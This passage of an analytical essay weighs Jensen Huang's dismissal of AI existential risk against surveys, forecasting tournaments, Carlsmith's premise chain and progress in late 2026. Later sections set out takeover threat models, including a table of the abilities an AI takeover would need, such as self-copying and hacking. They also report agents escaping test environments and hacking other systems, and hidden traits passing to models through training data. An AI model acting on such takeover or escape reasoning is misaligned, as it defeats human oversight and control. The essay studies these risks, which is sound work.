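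The same survey contains some of the best evidence for Huang's charge. AI Impacts put different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups. One group gave the probability that human *inability to control* advanced AI causes the catastrophe. This cannot be more probable than advances in AI causing the catastrophe, because it is one way that could happen. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader question. The medians exaggerate the inconsistency, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in answers can move the middle respondent from 5 to 10. The means are closer together but still in the wrong order, at about 19 per cent for the narrower outcome and 16 per cent for the broader one.

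Answers about timing varied even more. Respondents forecast a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was when machines could take over every *occupation*, the forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. People with firm beliefs would not change their answers so much with the wording.

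The survey does show that in 2023 a great many working researchers, most of whom had no company or policy to promote, put the chance of catastrophe well above zero. They may not have been good judges of it, since work on something like image recognition gives no special practice in forecasting the fate of civilisation. Nobody knows how the 85 per cent who did not answer would have changed the result. The responses are also three years old, and Axios observes that in the past year alone AI has made great leaps in autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research.

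A smaller survey helps explain the spread. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of the field's terms. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worried, or that only people who are already worried bother to learn them. In either case, many of the experts who give estimates in these surveys have never considered one of the main arguments about the risk.

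### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried to get more careful answers by making people explain and defend them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The other 80 were experts on particular dangers, including AI. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams where the two groups could try to persuade each other.

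Few of the participants will be alive in 2100, so the organisers needed a way to reward good forecasts about that year without waiting for the outcome. For the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn credit for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This rewards people for considering how a careful outsider would see the question, but it can also reward them for guessing the fashionable answer, and it doesn't check forecasts against what actually happens.

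The median superforecaster put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2 and 12 per cent. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, which excluded a future where billions survive under the permanent control of machines. The AI Impacts question included that future, so the experts' 3 per cent and the researchers' 5 per cent are estimates of different outcomes.

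Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and their skill may not carry over to forecasts about the next century. The experts had volunteered to spend months on questions about human extinction, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues. When the institute later scored the short-range questions, neither group was clearly more accurate.

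A companion survey of the public gives more reason to doubt such numbers. When the institute asked one group for the usual percentage, the typical answer for the risk of extinction was a few per cent. When it asked another group for odds of "1 in" some number, and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the typical answer was below one in a million. Trained forecasters are presumably more consistent, but the result suggests that an untrained person's "5 per cent" may mean only "unlikely".

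In a further project, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people from the two extremes and had them spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. They were about as far apart at the end, and their differences over what would happen in the next few years explained little of the gap. But when the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included a severe collapse in human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40. Much of the disagreement was about speed, as the sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive slowly and society to have time to adapt.

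The institute's newer work focuses more on things that people can check. In a 2025 study it asked 46 biosecurity specialists and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI systems could match a team of expert virologists in solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4 per cent with certain safeguards in place. An epidemic of that size would fall far short of extinction, but the design addresses part of Huang's complaint because it ties the estimate to a capability that researchers can test for and estimates how much safeguards might reduce the risk. Since 2025 the institute has also regularly asked a panel of several hundred experts about the next few years of AI, and it will soon be possible to check many of their forecasts.

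### Multiplying out the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the risk from an argument with six premises about the period to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities to get the chance that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability, if all earlier premises are true | Product so far |
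|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build powerful AI that pursues goals | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking: some unsafe systems seek power on a damaging scale | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

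The product is about 5 per cent, but it changes a lot if just two of the inputs change. A reader who thinks alignment is easier than Carlsmith does, and that people would usually stop a dangerous system in time, might give those two premises 10 per cent each instead of 40. The product then falls to 0.3 per cent, close to the superforecasters' figure. A pessimist who gives them 80 per cent each gets 21 per cent, about the same as Musk's estimate. Disagreement over these two premises is therefore enough to produce nearly the whole range of public estimates, and nobody can yet measure either one.

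Carlsmith's reviewers gave a wider range of estimates. Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which he wrote the report, asked them to assign their own probabilities to its premises. Tarsney arrived at 3.5 per cent, Thorstad at 0.00002 per cent, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, at more than 77 per cent. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to above 10 per cent within about a year.

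So the arithmetic gives the result no scientific authority, and Huang could fairly object that multiplying six made-up numbers only produces another. But Carlsmith's table shows critics which estimates they can dispute, whereas Musk's 20 per cent comes with no steps to examine. An engineer who believes that alignment is tractable can give reasons for lowering the 40 per cent in the third row and calculate how much that changes the result. The estimates can also be updated with new evidence. Progress since 2021, for example, has surely raised the first row without settling the third.

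### Where stories could distort the estimates

Fiction could affect these numbers through the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a story more probable than the same story with fewer details. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named the fallacy, tested it on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. The other half estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because it required the same break plus an invasion, but it was about three times as high, averaging 0.47 per cent against 0.14. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

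The answers to AI Impacts' two questions have the same pattern. One question mentions only "AI advances", while the other adds a cause, "inability to control" AI, which anyone who has seen *2001* can picture. Films may have influenced the answers, but this is only a guess, because the survey did not ask what respondents had watched or read. A written argument can have the same effect. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes almost month by month how competing labs might lose control of their systems. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offered it as one concrete path among many, which is legitimate, but readers may come away more convinced of that path than they should be.

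Breaking an argument into steps protects against this error but can lead to the opposite one. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each, and so about a 2 per cent chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky has since used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a long list of conditions makes almost anything look improbable.

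One cause is that people forget how much they would have learned by the later stages. A candidate who has survived two stages is stronger than anyone had thought, so his chances at the third should rise. If the first stage is a coin toss but each success lifts the odds of the next to 80 per cent, the chance of passing all six is 16 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent if every stage were a coin toss. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way, but estimating them takes effort, because one has to seriously imagine a world where four alarming things have already happened.

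The other cause is that a chain covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain covers AI systems that seek power on their own, but not people who use AI to make biological weapons, which is one of the paths Axios lists under "doom". If that route had an independent 2 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, including it would raise his total from about 5 per cent to about 7.

Stories can therefore make an estimate too high, and long chains of premises can make it too low. Nobody knows how large either error is in any particular figure, so it would be wrong to lower all the estimates because the people who made them like science fiction, or to raise them all because six premises are too many.

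### Whether governments should use them

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made a more careful version of Huang's argument. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate the probability. A forecaster can count similar cases, as insurers do, but they argue that nothing in history is similar enough to extinction by AI. A forecaster can also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for the path of an asteroid, but nobody has a theory of how advanced AI will behave in society. The third way is subjective judgement, and they see no sign that anyone is good at judging this risk.

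A forecaster's record is useful in most fields but helps little with very rare events. Suppose one forecaster habitually puts the risk of a disaster at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. After 100 cases, the first would expect one disaster and the second a tenth of one, so if nothing has happened, both look sensible. Because it would take many hundreds of comparable cases to tell them apart, and humanity will get at most one with AI, someone who always exaggerates small risks can keep a respectable record for life.

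Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number based on private intuition doesn't meet that duty. They recommend policies that would do good across a wide range of risk estimates, including that the danger is negligible.

A common reply is that policymakers still have to judge the risk even if nobody puts a number on it. A minister who decides against a safeguard is acting as though the risk were too small to justify it. Stating a probability opens that assumption to criticism, while phrases such as "remote" and "cannot be ruled out" hide it. This is a good reason to say what one believes, but it doesn't make the belief reliable enough to base a law on.

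Better evidence comes from fields where subjective estimates turned out to be informative. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. The working engineers said about 1 in 100, and the managers said about 1 in 100,000. By the time the program ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. The engineers had no long record of shuttle flights to work from, but their estimate was close, while the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

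AI forecasters have less evidence than the shuttle engineers had, however. The engineers had tested the parts and knew how often earlier rockets had failed. Researchers at AI labs can observe how their models behave in tests, but they have never seen anything like the later steps in Carlsmith's chain. Hubinger's 10 per cent is therefore more like an engineer's estimate for the early steps than for the last ones, which are closer to guesses.

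Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no legislature should set policy using a survey figure such as 3 or 20 per cent, because the evidence does not support that degree of precision. But unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high, so their argument gives no more support to a very low number than to a high one.

### The case of 0 per cent

Four days after he objected to made-up percentages, Huang gave his own figure of 0 per cent for 2030, in an interview excerpt that CBS released on 18 September. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that calling predictions ungrounded in science is a claim about evidence, whereas 0 per cent is a claim about probability, and that the labs do not use zero. (Despite the headline, the earlier remarks came from the All-In Summit in September, not August.) If the evidence is too thin for Hinton's 10 per cent,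 it is unclear what supports a figure that leaves no room for error.

In conversation, "0 per cent" usually means "too small to bother with", and on that reading Huang's figure for 2030 is in line with the forecasting tournament of 2022. According to CBS News, he was dismissing predictions that AI could destroy humanity in a few years. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent by 2100 were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, about 0.02 per cent would fall between September 2026 and the end of 2030. The AI experts' 3 per cent would give about 0.2 per cent. Both round to zero. An even spread is unrealistic, since the danger presumably grows as AI becomes more capable, but for forecasters who expected slow progress that would make the early share even smaller. Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent in a decade, also spread evenly, gives over 4 per cent by the end of 2030. That is too large to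 round to zero, so Huang's figure conflicts sharply with the views of some of the people who now build the systems.

Taken literally, a zero is much harder to defend. Forecasters often use a logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. Forecasts of 0, 0.4 and 5 per cent for catastrophe receive penalties of 0, 0.004 and 0.05 if the world survives, and of infinity, 5.5 and 3.0 if the catastrophe happens. The rule corresponds to a gambler who divides all his money among the possible outcomes in proportion to his beliefs, and so loses everything if he puts nothing on the outcome that occurs.

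The Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and result, is less harsh than the logarithmic score. It gives a wrong forecast of 0 per cent a penalty of 1 and a wrong forecast of 0.4 per cent a penalty of 0.992. Under either rule, Huang risks little by forecasting zero, because he gets no penalty if he is right and nobody will be left to calculate his score if he is wrong. The result in 2031 will also prove little. If the world still exists, as nearly everyone expects, Huang's logarithmic penalty will be only 0.004 lower than that of a forecaster who said 0.4 per cent.

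A literal zero also conflicts with Huang's advice to Klein that people should be "evidence based". Under Bayes' theorem, a person revises a probability by multiplying the prior odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.4 per cent chance starts with odds of 1 to 249. Evidence fifty times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't would raise her odds to 50 to 249, or a probability of about 17 per cent. Someone who starts at zero would still be at zero after multiplying by fifty, so no incident or experiment could ever change his mind. Huang surely doesn't mean this, since he wants companies to pause when they feel out of control.

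### What difference the number makes

How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government acting for a world of 8 billion people has two options, each of which would remove a tenth of whatever extinction risk exists. It could adopt a safeguard that costs $100 billion, or it could slow AI development for several years, at a cost of $20 trillion in lost output. These amounts are invented for illustration.

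| Probability of extinction | Expected lives saved by either policy | Cost per life, safeguard | Cost per life, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | No benefit at any price | No benefit at any price |
| 0.4% | 3.2 million | About $31,000 | About $6.3 million |
| 5% | 40 million | $2,500 | $500,000 |

If the government will spend up to $1 million to save a life, the safeguard is worth buying at any probability above about 0.01 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent and the AI experts' estimate of 5 per cent are both above that, so the two groups can agree to pay for it. The slowdown is worth its cost only above 2.5 per cent, so the two groups would vote differently on it.

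These results are only as reliable as the inputs. American regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million, and at $10 million the slowdown would already pay for itself at 0.25 per cent. The table also omits the possibility that a slowdown would delay life-saving medicines, or achieve nothing because other countries carried on.

Lowering the estimate from 0.4 per cent to zero, unlike lowering it from 5 per cent to 0.4, removes the case for even the cheapest measure against extinction, though the measure may still be worth having for other reasons. Huang has put the risk at zero only for 2030. To reject the measure on his figures, a government would need him to say zero for the decades after that as well.

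## Whether the danger requires an all-knowing AI

Huang has not explained how he arrived at 0 per cent for 2030, but one of his reasons for dismissing the danger is that nobody can build the "God AI" people fear. On No Priors, he described it as AI that understands many subjects "all supremely well". TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* paraphrased this as AI that "fully understands" them, a much stricter standard, since nobody fully understands physics. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, Huang called God AI a myth, but he expects it "someday", so his claim is about timing.

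As an argument against existential risk, it runs like this:

1. A God AI would be a single system that is supremely good at language, molecules, proteins, physics and the rest.
2. Nobody has one, and no researcher has a reasonable ability to create one.
3. Only a God AI could be an existential danger.
4. So AI is not an existential danger now, and will not be one soon.

The conclusion depends on the premise that only a God AI could be dangerous, which Huang has never said. He may not have meant to argue this way. He brought up God AI to defend open-source models, and the conversation turned to end-of-the-world warnings about two minutes later, according to No Priors' chapter times. Still, he called both ideas unhelpful, and the press reported them as one thought.

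He also argued that taking God AI seriously leads to absurdity. He said that if such a system were coming, people ought to stop everything, because it would be smart enough to work around any policy and governments would be pointless. Combined with his "someday", this argument is more alarming than he intended, because if a system that can evade any policy will eventually exist, governments have to act before it does.

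### What AI could do by late 2026

In December 2026 there is still no God AI. Huang's "galactic scales" of time, however, are harder to believe than they were in January.

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. However, Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

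OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundation of much of computer science. The hypothesis concerns the 3-SAT puzzle, which asks whether some setting of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that any method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

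General-purpose models have also moved into biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job biologists usually give to specialised systems. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). A laboratory that made 50 of them could expect five or six to bind. That is useful because the laboratory can test all 50, but it is far from complete mastery of protein design.

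These results came from several systems, so they are not evidence of a single God AI. But they count against another forecast Huang made on No Priors, that each lab would pick a specialty, as people do when they lack the time to learn everything equally well. The labs' models are becoming capable across a wider range of tasks, though the companies may still specialise in what they sell.

Huang's own predictions also fit badly with galactic scales. In March he told Lex Fridman that people would probably understand "the biological machine" in five years, and he described sending an AI version of himself at the speed of light to join a humanoid robot on a spaceship (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

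Models remain weak at work that calls for judgement. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached a contractor's level.

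AI can settle a famous conjecture and still fail at an ordinary research task. A likely reason is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on thousands of problems and learn from each result, while no program can reliably score the choice of a key finding. Some of the abilities that would make AI dangerous give quick feedback, as when an intruder finds out at once whether a password works, but others, such as planning to gain power over several years, do not.

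### Which abilities the danger depends on

Carlsmith's version of the risk argument does not assume that AI knows everything. It concerns systems that can plan, that understand how power would help them, and that outperform the best people at *some* of the tasks that give power, such as hacking, persuasion, research and military strategy. Bostrom gives a similar list in *Superintelligence* and adds that a system that excels at improving AI could use that skill to acquire the others.

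| Ability | Does an AI takeover depend on it? |
|---|---|
| Planning over months or years | Yes, because gaining power takes many steps against opposition |
| Copying itself | Almost certainly, because people could switch off a single copy |
| Hacking | Probably, to get computers and money without permission, though fraud or persuasion might do instead |
| AI research | Not strictly, but it could supply abilities the system lacks |
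| Designing molecules and proteins | Only if the takeover involves biological or chemical weapons |
| Supreme understanding of physics | No |
| All of the above in one system | No, because several systems could divide the work |

People have taken over states without mastering the sciences. Joseph Stalin rose to the top of the Soviet Union largely by controlling appointments in the Communist Party, and he had physicists build his atomic bomb. An AI with money and persuasive skill could likewise hire experts or use specialised models. But Stalin depended on many thousands of willing people, and an AI would have to find such people too, or machines that could replace them.

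Huang could reply that overpowering humanity means beating all its soldiers, virologists and network engineers at once, so the system would have to be the best at nearly everything. This is a good objection to scenarios where a single AI wins quickly. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs proteins, orders them from a laboratory and persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture forms the beginnings of a microscopic factory, in a process that eventually kills everyone. A system whose protein designs bind their targets one time in nine could not do that. The objection is weaker if people hand over control gradually, because an AI that already runs a country's power grid and its army's supplies does not have to defeat the people who gave it the job.

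TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* offers another answer to Huang, that present-day AI is dangerous enough. That may well be true of fraud and cyberattacks, but neither comes close to an existential catastrophe.

Running many copies of an AI can make up for some of its lack of breadth. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a post in which Huang said OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If one copy of such a model needed eight chips (an illustrative figure), the same 100,000 could run 12,500 copies at once, each working on a different part of a plan.

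An escaped copy would also be constrained by its need to find chips to run on. Huang made a related point at the All-In Summit, saying that high-school students and start-ups are unlikely to cause the worst problems because nobody outside the frontier labs has enough computing power (reported in Chinese by 龙, 2026, in *黄仁勋发声*). But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and anyone with money can rent chips.

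Huang has also questioned whether intelligence brings power. He told Fridman that about 60 people report directly to him and that all of them know more than he does in their own fields and are "superhuman to me", yet he directs them. He concluded that intelligence is "a commodity" and that character and determination matter more. He is right that the cleverest person in a company seldom runs it. But his staff want Nvidia to succeed, he can dismiss them, and the courts would protect him if they stole from him. People who warn about superhuman AI doubt that it would share its owners' aims or let them dismiss it. Besides, Fridman had earlier asked him about an AI that could do Huang's own job, including directing people, and Huang had said it was already here.

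### Huang on AGI and superintelligence

Fridman's test for AGI, artificial general intelligence, was a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered. He then pointed out a loophole, which was that Fridman had not said the company must last. An agent might write a simple app, a few billion people might pay 50 cents each for it, and the business might fold soon afterward. The chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia, he said, was "zero percent". (Roytburg credits Huang with this definition of AGI, but it was Fridman's.)

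Huang's remark about Nvidia is a better argument against near-term catastrophe than the absence of God AI. He has run the company for more than thirty years and has had to sustain its plans through repeated setbacks. An AI takeover would probably require some of that persistence, and models that rely on their first attempt at a research task do not seem to have it. But this is a limit of current agents, and engineers are working hard to remove it.

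In August, Huang told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone because AI had already reached it for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. On 6 September, days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, he announced on X that AGI had arrived. Eight days later, at the All-In Summit, he agreed that it had.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have drawn up a stricter ten-part test, based on what a well-educated adult can do. The system would have to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laugh at the right moments in a film and master a new video game within hours. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had asked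 GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

Halperin uses real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation, to judge whether investors expect AGI. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so they would be near 10 per cent if investors believed the labs' talk of 10 per cent growth. In a 2023 analysis, he and two co-authors argued that expecting extinction would also raise rates, because people who think they will die soon have little reason to save. Rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on AI, but they are still far below the level he would expect. Investors therefore seem to foresee neither riches nor disaster from AGI in the near future. They may be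 wrong, and traders have little incentive to bet on extinction because they would have little time to use the profits.

At the All-In Summit, Huang added that superintelligence already exists in some fields. He said he needs a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and that it has a tenth as many accidents as people do. He also counted protein synthesis and virtual screening, the search for promising drug molecules by computer. By this definition, superintelligence has existed since at least 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and it is mostly harmless. Bostrom uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field of interest, which is much closer to what the warnings are about.

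Some AI systems fall between a car that can only drive and a God AI. They can plan, write software and do research in many fields without being supreme in all of them. The frontier labs are building such systems, and Huang calls the latest of them AGI. This is consistent with his view that God AI is remote, because AGI is a much lower bar. But if AGI is already here, the fact that God AI is far off is little evidence that the danger is too.

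### Self-improvement as ordinary engineering

Good's "intelligence explosion" depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Huang told the All-In Summit that some people have weaponised the term by suggesting a process that spirals out of control. According to 龙, he described self-improvement as a set of sensible techniques. A model can learn from examples in its instructions, save procedures that worked and criticise its own attempts. Developers can also train it through reinforcement learning, which rewards successes, or on synthetic data, which consists of examples written by models.

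He also mentioned low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way to improve a model without retraining all of it. A language model consists largely of tables of numbers. Suppose one table, *W*, has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Developers leave it unchanged and train two smaller tables, *B* with 10,000 rows and 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows and 10,000 columns. The model then uses *W* + *BA*. This requires adjusting 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Over time, developers can retrain the base model on the experience it has accumulated.

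Huang is right that engineers understand these techniques and use them every day, but a process made of ordinary steps can still accelerate. How much it accelerates depends on how much of the research AI takes over. Amdahl's law, which Huang explained to Fridman while discussing computer design, helps estimate the effect. If calculation is half of a job, doing it infinitely fast only doubles the speed of the whole job. More generally, if AI does a share *s* of the research *k* times as fast as people, the research as a whole goes 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as fast.

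Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a piece of work is not the same as doing it alone. Even if Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The limit would be 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent, although experiments would still take time to run. Huang can fairly say that this is not yet a runaway process, but the share has grown very quickly, and the last few percentage points would speed up research far more than the first 26.

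Huang's main safeguard is testing before release. He said a company can practise self-improvement internally, but before releasing a product it has to evaluate it and check for regressions, which are things the old version did properly and the new one does not. He similarly told CBS that the industry would never ship products before they were ready. He also told CBS that the industry should go as fast as it can, irrespective of anyone else, which Dina points out is a different claim.

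Testing before release protects customers, but a model that does research works inside the company long before anyone can buy it. It writes code, runs experiments and may have access to the computers that store it, so it could copy itself or sabotage a safety test without ever going on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. Huang said at the All-In Summit that all the real problems so far had come from the labs. If he is right, a check at release comes after the most dangerous stage.

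Self-improvement can also pass on flaws that such a check would miss. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though the numbers never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model, as they often would if a lab improved its own system step by step. A regression test would not catch the new preference, because the second model could still do everything it had done before.

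## The argument from failed AI predictions

Huang also argues that the people who warn about AI have been wrong before. At the All-In Summit, he listed predictions that he said had all failed, and asked people to keep a record of them and hold someone responsible. He did not name anyone who had made them. The fullest versions of his list are in Chinese, in Wallstreetcn's transcript and on the technology news site DoNews. The table matches each item with the closest original prediction.

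| Huang's version | Closest original | Original deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will completely replace radiologists within five years | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists | Five years, perhaps ten | Wrong at five years, and hospitals still want more radiologists |
| AI will write 90% of code within 6 to 12 months | Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Three to six months | Wrong for software in general, but Anthropic reports passing 90% in September 2026 |
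| Half of entry-level jobs will vanish within 6 to 9 months | Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years | Has not happened, but the period runs to May 2030 |
| Half of white-collar jobs will vanish next year | No close match | – | Has not happened |
| GPT-2 is too dangerous to release | OpenAI, February 2019 | None | OpenAI released it in full nine months later |
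| Llama 3 is too dangerous to release | No clear source | None | Meta released it in 2024 |

None of these is a forecast of extinction. Four are about work and two are about whether a company should publish a model.

### Radiologists

Hinton made his remark at a machine learning conference in Toronto in November 2016. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down, and said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would do better than they did within five years, but added that it might take ten.

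Huang leaves out the ten years and turns a claim about performance into one about the end of a profession. This reading is not unfair, since the advice to stop training radiologists only makes sense if hospitals will soon need far fewer of them. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang used the case against Hinton again in September 2026, when Klein brought up Hinton's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

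Radiology has done very well as a profession. According to the commentary on Huxiu, American programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and filled almost all of them. By its figures, radiologists earned an average of $571,000 that year, up 9 per cent, and there were about 4,333 vacancies this March, which took an average of 130 days to fill.

Huang's explanation is one of the better parts of his case. Ma reported in May that Huang distinguishes a job's tasks from its purpose. For radiologists, reading scans is a task, while the purpose is to help diagnose patients. In Wallstreetcn's account of the Klein interview, he adds that AI lets radiologists handle more cases, which increases hospitals' revenue and their demand for radiologists.

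Some rough arithmetic supports him. A study of three Vancouver hospitals, published in 2013, found that radiologists spent only about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI had taken over all the interpretation, each scan would have needed 64 per cent as much of a radiologist's time. But the number of scans in America grew by 31 per cent between early 2018 and early 2024, according to Huxiu, so hospitals would still have needed 84 per cent as many radiologists as before (0.64 × 1.31 = 0.84).

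AI does more of the interpretation than one would guess from the job figures, but not all of it. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Compared with the usual method, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and the screening found 29 per cent more cancers. General-purpose models did worse than radiologists on hard cases. In a test of 50 difficult scans in September 2025, radiologists made the right diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, trainees 45 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 only 30 per cent. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 per cent. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores don't show whether the ten-year version of Hinton's prediction, whose deadline was last month, was right about image analysis.

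Huang accepts that Hinton's prediction about computer vision was right. He said so to Fridman in March, and later told the All-In audience that AI had automated the reading of scans. The excerpts in *From Jensen Huang* include both remarks. Hinton wrongly assumed that a machine that could read scans would replace radiologists.

### Whether the forecast put students off

Huang says the forecast also did harm by scaring students away from radiology. The commentary on Huxiu argues that Hinton helped cause today's shortage of radiologists and that patients are waiting longer because of it.

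Surveys support the first claim. In a study of 322 Canadian medical students, published in 2019, 68 per cent agreed that AI would reduce demand for radiologists. About one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI would stop them. In a British survey of 484 students the following year, 49 per cent said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. Hinton was not the only possible cause, because two months before he spoke, Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel had written in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work.

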